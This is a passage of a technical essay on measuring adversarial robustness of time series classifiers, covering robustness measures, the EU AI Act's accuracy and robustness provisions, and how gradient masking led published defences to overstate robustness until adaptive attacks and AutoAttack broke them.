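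Han and colleagues added random noise to an altered recording, smoothed the result and repeated this 1,000 times. The network misclassified all 1,000 versions. Noise still produced adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had attacked successfully. The errors thus fill regions around the altered recordings. However, the attack had already pushed those recordings into such regions, so the experiment does not measure how often noise would push an unaltered recording into one. Tests with realistic noise measure that directly.

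Many faults also exceed any small perturbation budget; a detached electrode, for example, can flatten a whole trace. High robust accuracy therefore rules out some harm if the attack was strong enough, but low robust accuracy is poor evidence of danger.

A robustness score could help in choosing between models with similar accuracy, because one may fail under much smaller input changes than the other. Near-ties in accuracy, like the one between HC2 and its runner-up, are common at the top of the archive's rankings.

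How much accuracy is worth giving up for robustness is harder to settle. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison that makes the trade-off explicit. Let C be a model's clean accuracy, R its robust accuracy and p the share of inputs that an attacker alters. The expected accuracy is

A = (1 − p) · C + p · R

Suppose model 1 has C = 0.90 and R = 0.20, and model 2 has C = 0.88 and R = 0.50. Model 2 is the better choice when p exceeds

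(C₁ − C₂) / [(C₁ − C₂) + (R₂ − R₁)] = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30) = 6.25%

In the published comparison, which used image classifiers, the threshold for preferring a defended model to an undefended one was 7.1%. A third model was not the best choice at any p, although it had higher clean accuracy than the defended model and higher robust accuracy than the undefended one. The threshold also depends on the strength of the attack. If a stronger attack lowered R₂ from 0.50 to 0.25 and left R₁ unchanged, the threshold would rise to 29%. Goodfellow argues in the same paper that it is usually too optimistic to assume an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume one always is.

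Without an attacker, p is the share of inputs that ordinary faults damage as badly as the attack would, which is probably close to zero. If so, greater robustness isn't worth a noticeable loss of accuracy, but it is still a reason to prefer one of two equally accurate models.

Small changes can matter even without an attacker. If a sensor is accurate to within ±0.05, the true series could lie anywhere within 0.05 of the recorded one at each point. If the predicted label changes within that range, the measurement does not determine the label, however unlikely the worst case is. The rounding differences that Dau and colleagues found are a similar case. For this purpose, the perturbation budget should equal the instrument's precision. How much the robustness score adds in practice also depends on how closely it follows accuracy, because a score that accuracy already predicts would distinguish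 few models that accuracy doesn't.

Developers improve what a benchmark ranks. The archive may already have shaped HIVE-COTE in this way, and a published robustness ranking could encourage similar work on robustness. The literature on images supports this prediction, as Gilmer and colleagues attribute the many papers on norm-bounded attacks partly to rules that are easy to score.

The same history also supports an objection to the incentive argument. Goodfellow and two colleagues had introduced the norm-bounded test as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to other problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions were instead optimised directly for the score and did not carry over. They demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with a defence that nobody had yet broken for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only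 the background and left the digit legible, the defence's robust accuracy was 0%. Drawing a single random line across the image also fooled it, after a median of six attempts. A time series archive that scored only ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 would encourage the same narrow progress, and developers might lose clean accuracy in the process. The incentive argument therefore needs a separate argument that the scored changes are worth resisting.

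Testing robustness can reveal that a model uses something cardiologists ignore, because its answer changes when they see no relevant difference. Han and colleagues suggest that clinicians are more robust because they rely on coarse features, such as the interval between heartbeats and the shape of the P wave, the small bump before each beat. These features have a physical meaning and change little under small perturbations. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review, notes that physicians may hesitate to act on a prediction if they can't tell whether it rests on physiology or on artefacts of the dataset.

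This argument doesn't depend on whether there are attackers or how often faults occur, since the altered input is used only to probe the model. A robustness score doesn't identify the feature the model relies on, so someone has to examine where the successful changes fall and ask an expert whether those parts of the series should matter. A good score also doesn't rule out reliance on an irrelevant feature, because such a feature can be coarse too. For instance, a GunPoint classifier that relied on the absolute height of the hand might still withstand small changes at every point.

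When no attacker exists, the security argument no longer applies, and the diagnosis argument is weakened least of the five. Gilmer and colleagues accept reasons other than security for studying small perturbations, as long as researchers state them. One such reason is that a change below some size should never alter the correct class, so each labelled example also gives the correct label for inputs very close to it. An evaluator can then test a model on inputs that nobody has labelled by hand.

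### The price of a second score

Apruzzese and colleagues take an economic view of security, in which a defence is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it costs. They cite the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why his team should prioritise adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got through. This argues against paying for defences, but measuring robustness can be much cheaper than improving it.

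Measuring robustness takes extra computation and human effort, though. A PGD test with 40 steps and five starting points needs 200 gradient computations for every series, whereas measuring clean accuracy needs one prediction. A comparison on the scale of Middlehurst and colleagues' would mean attacking 3,360 trained models per method. The black-box attacks needed for methods such as HIVE-COTE may call a slow classifier thousands of times per series. Computing time also leaves out human effort, and an attack that uses fewer queries can take people longer. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a contest to evade phishing detectors in which the winning team of two used only 320 queries but took 42 days, while a single contestant used 608 queries and finished in 12 days.

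A more serious objection is that a badly measured robustness score may mislead readers more than no score. Without a score, readers know that robustness is unknown, but they may deploy a model because they see a score of 80%. Badly measured scores tend to be too high, because a weak attack makes a model look robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examines nine defences accepted at a leading conference and reports new attacks that circumvented seven of them.

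Low scores can mislead too, and so can robust accuracy reported without clean accuracy. A program that labelled every recording in the competition data "normal" would be right about 60% of the time, and no attack could lower that figure. Its robust accuracy would be higher than that of Han and colleagues' network, which is 23%. Readers would understand why if they also saw the clean accuracies, 60% for the program and 88% for the network. This is a reason to report both scores together, with the attack and its budget, and to leave out the robustness score when nobody has run a serious attack.

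### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require some developers to provide information about both accuracy and robustness. Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act place this duty on companies that provide AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. A researcher who publishes a ranking on the UCR archive has no duty under either article.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page on the EU AI Act says high-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article separates two properties that machine-learning researchers often both call robustness. Paragraph 15(4), on robustness, asks that systems be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which is close to corruption robustness. Paragraph 15(5), on cybersecurity, calls for measures against adversarial examples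 "where appropriate". A provider could therefore report robustness in the Act's sense without running any adversarial attacks.

The two articles also differ on what a provider must disclose. Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them, but does not mention robustness. Article 13(3)(b)(ii) is broader and, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires the instructions to cover the robustness and cybersecurity referred to in Article 15 as well. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide by the aai-institute, explains that under the same clause the stated levels are those used in testing and validation, and the provider must add circumstances that could affect them. Customers will therefore receive information on robustness next to accuracy, but neither article prescribes a norm, a perturbation budget, an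 attack or a pass mark.

Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other relevant performance metrics, in cooperation with stakeholders such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. It does not create a benchmark or require anyone to use one. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) is a legal and technical analysis written partly to inform this work, because the Act's terms differ from those of machine-learning research. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), an issue paper on Articles 13 and 15, attributes much of the difficulty to the Act's scope, which covers very different techniques and uses.

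Neither article applies yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page lists the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 13 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

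The delay is sixteen months for the first group and twelve for the second, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. It describes the Commission's draft guidelines as placing medical devices in the second group, so a heartbeat classifier sold as a medical device would probably have until August 2028 if it counts as high-risk. A program that authenticates coffee matches none of the Annex III areas.

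Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, its system is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The others were still in development, which leaves providers without a harmonised method for measuring accuracy or robustness.

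## Which measures are computed from attacks, and when do they disagree?

A harmonised standard for robustness would have to choose a measure, and that choice can affect which classifier ranks first. Most measures are based on which test inputs the attack caused the classifier to mislabel and how large a change each one took, but they combine these results into a single number in different ways.

Suppose an evaluator runs the same attack on three classifiers, using 100 test series from two equally common classes. Two of the classifiers, A and B, are ordinary trained models. The third always predicts the first class, like the program in the previous section that labelled every recording "normal".

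| Series labelled correctly | A | B | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Under attack, ε = 0.1 | 45 | 42 | 50 |
| Under attack, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 25 | 50 |

### Scores at a fixed budget

Let f be the classifier, xᵢ one of n test series and yᵢ its true label. Robust accuracy at budget ε is

R(ε) = (1/n) · #{i : f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every change δ tried with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

The sign # means "the number of". Leaving the series unaltered counts as one of the changes tried, so R(0) equals the clean accuracy C. A better attack can only lower R(ε), so an attack gives an upper bound on the true value. Certified accuracy, which rests on proofs, gives a lower bound.

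Three other scores compare R with C:

- absolute drop = C − R(ε)
- relative drop = (C − R(ε)) / C
- attack success rate = (correctly labelled series whose label the attack changes) / (correctly labelled series)

At ε = 0.1 the three classifiers score as follows:

| Measure | A | B | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 45% | 42% | 50% |
| Absolute drop | 45 points | 28 points | 0 points |
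| Relative drop | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 40% | 0% |

A has the higher robust accuracy, but B loses less accuracy under attack and resists a larger share of the attacks. The attack success rate for B covers only the 70 series it labelled correctly before the attack and leaves out the 30 it had already got wrong. A is the better choice at this budget for a user who expects every input to be attacked, because it gives more correct answers.

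The constant classifier scores best on all four measures. If its class made up only 30 of the 100 series, its robust accuracy would fall to 30%, the lowest of the three, but its drop and success rate would still be zero. Drops and success rates therefore mean little without the clean accuracy. A reader can also compute the robust accuracy R from the clean accuracy C and the success rate S, since R = C · (1 − S). Karim and colleagues proposed counting adversarial examples, which gives the numerator of S but not its denominator.

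Relative drop and success rate agree here because the evaluator never counts an example as correct after the attack if the model misclassified it before. ResNet's accuracy on yoga after BIM included examples that the attack had corrected, so the relative drop was 85% although the success rate was probably 100%.

*ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) chooses among 14 networks for multichannel time series, by accuracy when the incoming data look clean and by attack success rate when they look attacked. It counts any changed prediction as a success. A network that had collapsed to a single answer during training would therefore rank first when the data look attacked, because its predictions never change.

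### Scores based on distance

A success rate at a fixed budget doesn't show how much of the budget the attack needed. Some researchers therefore add the mean distance of successful attacks, which averages ‖δᵢ‖ over the series whose label changed. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, report it in the ℓ2 norm for five networks, using the UCR archive. Their results under PGD are:

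| Network | Attack success rate | Mean distance of successes |
|---|---|---|
| TS2V | 0.508 | 1.275 |
| MACNN | 0.513 | 0.697 |
| LSTM-FCN | 0.639 | 1.373 |
| Inception | 0.648 | 1.325 |
| ResNet18 | 0.869 | 0.656 |

A robust model should have a low attack success rate and a large distance. ResNet18 comes last on both measures, but each of the other four models ranks differently on the two. MACNN is second by success rate and fourth by distance, while LSTM-FCN is third by success rate and first by distance.

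The distance is the less trustworthy of the two, because it leaves out every series that withstood the attack. A and B show the effect. Assume that the attack finds the smallest sufficient change for each series, up to 0.2, and that these sizes spread evenly within each band. The changes below 0.1 then average 0.05, and those between 0.1 and 0.2 average 0.15:

A: (45 · 0.05 + 35 · 0.15) / 80 = 0.094

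B: (28 · 0.05 + 17 · 0.15) / 45 = 0.088

A appears slightly more robust, although it lost 80 of its 90 correct labels and B lost only 45 of 70. If the 25 series that B still labels correctly at 0.2 were all misclassified at 0.19 instead, B would be more fragile. Yet its mean distance would rise to 0.124, making it appear more robust, because the newly lost series are the hardest to attack and raise the average.

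Researchers who compare attacks face the opposite problem, since they take a small distance as a sign of a subtle attack. Li and colleagues tested an attack called SWAP, which pushes a model's prediction towards the class it ranks second, with and without a penalty on the ℓ2 size of the change. Against MACNN, the penalty cut the mean distance from 0.831 to 0.262, but the success rate also fell, from 0.580 to 0.402. Some of the drop in distance probably occurs because the penalised attack fails on series that need a large change, which leaves only the easier series in the mean.

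### Minimal perturbation and DeepFool

Evaluators can avoid this selection by measuring a distance for every series. This distance is the size of the minimal perturbation, the smallest change to a series that alters its predicted label, and evaluators can report the mean or median over the test set. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a fast way to estimate the minimal perturbation.

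DeepFool exploits the fact that the answer is simple for a linear classifier. If the label depends on the sign of s(x) = w·x + b, the nearest point with s = 0 lies at an ℓ2 distance of |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂, straight along w. For other classifiers, the algorithm treats s as linear near the current point, jumps to where that approximation reaches zero, and repeats:

x ← x − s(x) · ∇s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖₂²

With more than two classes, each jump goes to the nearest approximated boundary. The process can stall exactly on the boundary, so the algorithm lengthens the total change by 2% at the end.

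On the three-point series from the first section, DeepFool's jumps lower the score s from 0.6 to 0.28, 0.04 and then 0.001. The total change is about (−0.19, 0.08, −0.05), with an ℓ2 size of 0.21. BIM's change has a larger ℓ2 size, 0.3, because BIM searches for any change within an ℓ∞ budget without minimizing its ℓ2 size. DeepFool doesn't guarantee the smallest change either, so its result is also an upper limit on the smallest size.

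To summarise a whole test set, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each distance by the size of the input and take the mean:

normalised robustness = mean over the test set of ‖rᵢ‖₂ / ‖xᵢ‖₂

where rᵢ is the change that DeepFool found. For time series, the division has a convenient consequence. A z-normalised series of m points has an ℓ2 size of √m, so the ratio equals the root-mean-square change per point, in standard deviations. Results for series of 24 and 2,400 points then share a scale. On raw data the ratio can mislead. If a series varies by one unit around a mean of 100, the same change yields a ratio about a hundred times smaller than it would after z-normalisation.

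A poor estimate can reverse a robustness ranking. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared two image networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. DeepFool gave normalised distances of 0.0027 for CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, so CaffeNet was more robust. FGSM gave 0.035 and 0.047, which reverses the order. The FGSM distances are more than ten times too large, partly because one gradient step is a crude search and partly because the researchers used a single ε for all images, the smallest that fooled 90% of them, when most images need less. They also compared two networks on each of two other datasets, and both methods gave the same order there.

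DeepFool has no perturbation budget and normally continues until the label changes, so its success rate mostly reflects whether the search finished. Kocal and colleagues include DeepFool among the seven attacks they use to compute success rates, but for that attack the distance between the original and perturbed inputs would be more informative.

An evaluator also has to decide what distance to give a series that the model mislabels from the start. One convention sets it to zero, because no change is needed to get a wrong answer. Another leaves such series out. The choice reverses the order of A and B, again assuming evenly spread sizes:

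| Median minimal perturbation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 series, initial errors count as 0 | 0.089 | 0.071 |
| Correctly labelled series only | 0.100 | 0.141 |

The first row gives the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%, and the second gives the budget at which it falls to half the clean accuracy. The two budgets therefore disagree in the same way as robust accuracy and success rate, but in units of distance. A median has a practical advantage over a mean because it doesn't depend on how far the attack must go for the most resistant series. The mean is infinite for the constant classifier, for example.

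### Which label the score compares with

DeepFool looks for a change in the model's own first answer, whether or not that answer was right. Robust accuracy, as defined above, compares the model's answers with the true label. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, set out both definitions as error rates. Written as accuracies, they are

R(ε) = share of series with f(x + δ) = y for all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

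R′(ε) = share of series with f(x + δ) = f(x) for all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

At ε = 0, R equals the clean accuracy, while R′ is 100% for every classifier, however bad. The difference between them is the share of series with a stable wrong label, so

R(ε) ≤ R′(ε) ≤ R(ε) + (1 − C)

Some of the series that A and B mislabel will keep their wrong label at ε = 0.1. If 6 of A's 10 and 20 of B's 30 do, R′ is 51% for A and 62% for B, and B overtakes A. The constant classifier's R′ is 100%, twice its clean accuracy.

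A "robust accuracy" above the clean accuracy is therefore a sign that someone used R′ or counted wrong predictions that the attack corrected. R′ is still useful because it shows how sensitive a model is, and evaluators can compute it on unlabelled recordings. "Stability" would be a better name for it, since a model can be stable and wrong.

### Robust accuracy as a curve

At ε = 0.1, A has 3 more correct labels than B, but at ε = 0.2 it has 15 fewer. If robust accuracy falls in a straight line between the measured budgets, the two curves cross at about ε = 0.117. If researchers tested only one of these two budgets, their choice of budget would determine which model they recommended.

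Göpfert and colleagues proposed reporting the whole curve of robustness against ε instead of one point on it. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then showed that such crossings occur between published models. They took small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, and measured their ℓ∞ robustness. Converted from error rates to robust accuracy, the results are:

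| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best method at a budget of 1/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255, though only by a point. All three budgets are within the range researchers commonly use for this dataset. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 reported a single budget, five reported a handful, and only five gave a full analysis.

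Testing a few more budgets doesn't guarantee that a ranking will hold at the budgets in between. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two separate finite lists of budgets, there are data and two classifiers, both with perfect clean accuracy, such that one is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. The construction is artificial, and real curves may cross only once or twice.

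Curves can also reveal when a model was trained to suit the test. On MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images, the curves of models trained for ε = 0.1 changed slope at about that value. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the class boundaries just beyond the budget at which the models would be scored.

The curve and the minimal perturbations contain the same information. If series that the model already misclassifies are assigned a minimal perturbation of zero, R(ε) is the share of series whose minimal perturbation exceeds ε, so one distance per series is enough to draw the whole curve. The area under the curve equals the mean minimal perturbation. Finding these distances with a strong attack takes a lot of computation, which Risse and colleagues name as the main limitation for large models and datasets.

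A curve still depends on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues show that changing the norm only stretches or compresses a linear classifier's curve horizontally, but the factor differs between classifiers. For example, one classifier might read a single point of a 96-point series while another averages all 96. If the first changes its label when its point moves by 0.5, its minimal perturbation is 0.5 in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. If the second changes its label when every point moves by 0.1, its minimal perturbation is 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.98 in the ℓ2 norm. The single-point classifier is therefore five times as robust as the averaging one in the ℓ∞ norm, but about half as robust in the ℓ2 norm.

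Ranking models requires reducing each curve to a single number, and there are several ways to do this. The average height between ε = 0 and 0.2 is 47.5% for A and 44.75% for B, and the constant classifier again ranks first at 50%. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) fits curves to results under random noise and uses the average share of the range over which one model's curve is better than the others'. A simple version of this gives A 58% of the range up to 0.2. If the range ended at 0.4 and B stayed ahead, A's share would be 29%. The published index also removes the height of each curve before comparing shapes, which discards information about accuracy. Any such number should be reported with the curve, not in place of it.

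### The share of nearby points that fail

All the measures so far depend on the worst change found, so they don't show how common harmful changes are. For example, the equally weighted 96-point classifier from the previous section may change a series' label when every point moves by 0.051 in the wrong direction, but moving each point up or down by 0.1 at random would change the label only about once in six million tries.

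Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed to measure how common such changes are. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen nearby input violates a stated requirement. For a classifier, the requirement is that the label stays the same, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) writes the probability as

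I(x) = P(f(X′) ≠ f(x)), with X′ drawn at random from around x

The result depends on the distribution the evaluator chooses for X′, just as an attack depends on a norm and a budget. Like DeepFool, this version compares against the model's original prediction.

Very small probabilities are hard to estimate by plain sampling, so Webb and colleagues split the task into stages. They draw thousands of nearby inputs and keep the 10% that come closest to a violation. They copy these, move the copies at random without letting any end up farther from a violation than the farthest input they kept, and again keep the closest 10%. Each stage multiplies the estimate by about 0.1, so an event with probability one in a million takes about six stages. The procedure stops when violations appear or when the estimate falls below a preset minimum.

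They tested it on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, with 500 requirements that other researchers had already checked by proof. The network could violate 172 of them. Staged sampling found a violation for all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling with ten billion draws took about 3 minutes and missed the eight rarest violations.

Webb and colleagues argue that the distance to the nearest adversarial example is weak evidence of how many there are, but they concede that this distance may matter more against a capable adversary. An attacker needs only one adversarial example, and Webb and colleagues' method can miss those that fill too small a share of the neighbourhood.

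Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turned the probability into a pass mark. An input fails if more than a share ρ of the nearby points get a wrong label:

failure rate = share of inputs with P(f(x + δ) ≠ y) > ρ

With ρ = 0.01, a model passes on an input if it correctly labels at least 99% of the random changes. Setting ρ = 0 is almost the same as requiring correct labels in the worst case, except that failures with zero probability are allowed. Robey and colleagues argue that training against the worst case sacrifices accuracy to guard against a few rare points. That argument is good when the changes occur by chance, but poor when someone is searching for those points.

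Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, built a benchmark for this kind of robustness, with 229 trained models on seven image datasets. Two versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show how far it can differ from adversarial robustness:

| Score | Standard training | Adversarial training (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.85% | 83.83% |
| Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks) | 0.0% | 46.34% |
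| Correct under random noise of up to 0.03 | 97.64% | 99.63% |
| Correct under random noise of up to 0.12 | 47.07% | 94.85% |

The standard model fails on every image under attack but hardly ever under slight noise. Training on randomly perturbed images raised its score at 0.12 to 70.48%, but robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was only 0.05%. Adversarial training improved both measures, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it brings robustness to noise "for free", though it lowers clean accuracy.

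The first two rows cover all test images, but the noise scores cover only those that the model initially labelled correctly. Multiplying the noise scores by clean accuracy puts them on the same basis as the other rows. At 0.03, the standard model then keeps 92.6% of all images correct and the adversarially trained model 83.5%, which reverses their order. At 0.12, the adversarially trained model is still well ahead, with 79.5% against 44.6%.

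Zhang and colleagues chose the narrower denominator deliberately. They report that Robey and colleagues' code included images the model had mislabelled from the start, and object that a model shouldn't get credit for being "robustly wrong". The objection is sound for scores that compare later predictions with the model's first one. Robey and colleagues' formula compares them with the true label, so it counts a stable wrong answer as a failure rather than giving the model credit for it.

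## When can a measured robust accuracy be trusted?

All of these measures depend on how well somebody searched for adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack proves a model is vulnerable, but a model is robust only if every attack within the threat model fails. When an attack finds nothing, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor. Attacks therefore give only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and these don't establish a ranking. If the best attacks leave one classifier at 20% and another at 60%, a better attack could still push the second below the first.

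### How a fragile model can defeat a gradient attack

Suppose a classifier reads a single measurement x, computes the score s = 1000 · (x − 0.5) and answers "normal" if s is positive. It converts the score to a confidence p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and the loss for a normal input is L = −log p. The slope of the loss is

dL/dx = −1000 · (1 − p)

At x = 0.6 the score is 100, and 1 − p is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A computer working to the usual seven digits rounds p to 1 and gets a slope of exactly zero. FGSM and BIM multiply their steps by the sign of the slope, so x does not move, and an evaluator records the input as robust at ε = 0.2 even though the label changes at x = 0.5, which is 0.1 away.

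Dividing the score by 1,000 doesn't change any input's label, because the sign of s stays the same. But p at x = 0.6 is now 0.525 and the slope is −0.475, so FGSM moves x down to 0.4 and changes the label. Both versions of the classifier are equally fragile, but the first has gradient masking, a property that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found the same problem in a published model for CIFAR-10 photographs. The model's scores were so large that the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. An improved version of PGD lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, but other attacks with the same budget lowered it to 40.22%.

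### How published defences fell

The nine defences that Athalye and his co-authors tested came from a 2018 conference, and their developers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. The seven that fell, six completely and one partially, all relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, a form of masking that follows from the defence's design. Three of the six show different ways in which a gradient can become useless, all at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031:

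| Defence | Problem for the attacker | Accuracy under the original attack | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Output changes in steps | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Gradient differs on every run | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Gradient passes through a very long computation | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's output but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. This technique, which they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), also worked against PixelDefend. Against random resizing, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

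The thermometer encoding paper had already reported a warning sign. Adversarial examples made for a different model cut accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% left by an attack with full access to the model. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% at the same budget, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. Adversarial training was one of two defences, out of nine, whose claims held up under testing.

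Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular model or defence being tested. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the newer defences they studied, which came from three leading conferences, although nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering whether it suited their own. Others had optimised a loss that poorly indicated whether an attack had succeeded, so even finding its maximum could have missed adversarial examples.

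The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, usually close to plain gradient descent on a better loss. For most of the defences, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model. This is strong evidence that a reviewer can't accept a robustness score just because the paper describes its attack as adaptive. It is not an estimate of how many published defences fail, because they chose the thirteen defences for variety and left out near-duplicates.

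### Checks on an attack

An evaluator can detect some bad searches from the pattern of results. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compiled a checklist from evaluations that had gone wrong. Its most useful tests for a benchmark include these:

| Expected result | Why |
|---|---|
| Success rises with ε and eventually reaches 100% | A larger budget allows every smaller change, and an unlimited one allows any input at all |
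| Iterated attacks beat one-step attacks | They can correct a step that overshoots |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | The attacker has more information |
| Random noise finds nothing that gradients miss | A directed search should beat guessing |
| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | The search has converged |
| The attack breaks a deliberately vulnerable model | This shows that the attack works and its code is correct |

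The one-measurement classifier fails the random-noise test. A random point within 0.2 of x = 0.6 falls below 0.5 a quarter of the time, so a few random guesses are likely to succeed even though the gradient attack cannot move. A long series is harder to test with random noise because random errors mostly cancel, as the earlier example with 96 points showed.

Some results from time series studies also fail some of these checks. One example is FGSM's failure against ResNet on FordA at large ε, where the figures measure the weakness of the attack. *Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing* (Liu and Luo, 2024) reports a more recent example. Its attack makes random changes to stretches of a series and uses the classifier's confidence in each class to decide which changes to keep. On a gesture dataset, it succeeded on 100% of series at ε = 0.2 but on only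 97.57% at ε = 0.3. The true success rate cannot fall as ε grows, because every change allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.3. The attack did not try the changes that had worked at 0.2 again at 0.3, because it moves every point by exactly ε.

For the same dataset, Liu and Luo list a success rate of 58.0% for PGD at ε = 0.3 and 100% for an earlier black-box attack. If both attacks targeted the same network, either the network masks its gradients or PGD was run with poor settings. In either case, a robust accuracy based on PGD alone would be much too high.

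Carlini and colleagues also advise counting an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose a classifier labels all 100 test series correctly, one attack fools 30 of them and another fools a different 30. Robust accuracy is then 40%, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works on each series. Reporting either attack alone would give 70%.

They stress that the checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a worthless defence could pass every test on it and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not pass them all.

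### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning, because even researchers who tried to follow the checklist had overestimated robustness. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if all four fail:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the usual training loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then restarts from the best point so far.
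- **APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that reaches another class, using a linear approximation of the boundary as DeepFool does.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients, and stops after 5,000 queries.

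The loss in the second attack is the difference of logits ratio. Logits are the scores z that a network computes before it converts them to confidences. In the simpler, untargeted form, with z₁ and z₃ as the highest and third-highest scores and y as the correct class, the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − largest other score) / (z₁ − z₃)

Scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, give −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 still gives −0.5, so the trick in the one-measurement example would not hide anything.

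The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD attack on the training loss. The automatic step size lowered this to 54.00%, and adding the new loss lowered it further to 48.53%.

Each attack can fail badly on some models, as three CIFAR-10 models with almost identical budgets show (robust accuracy in %):

| Model | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
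|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Model with very large scores | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

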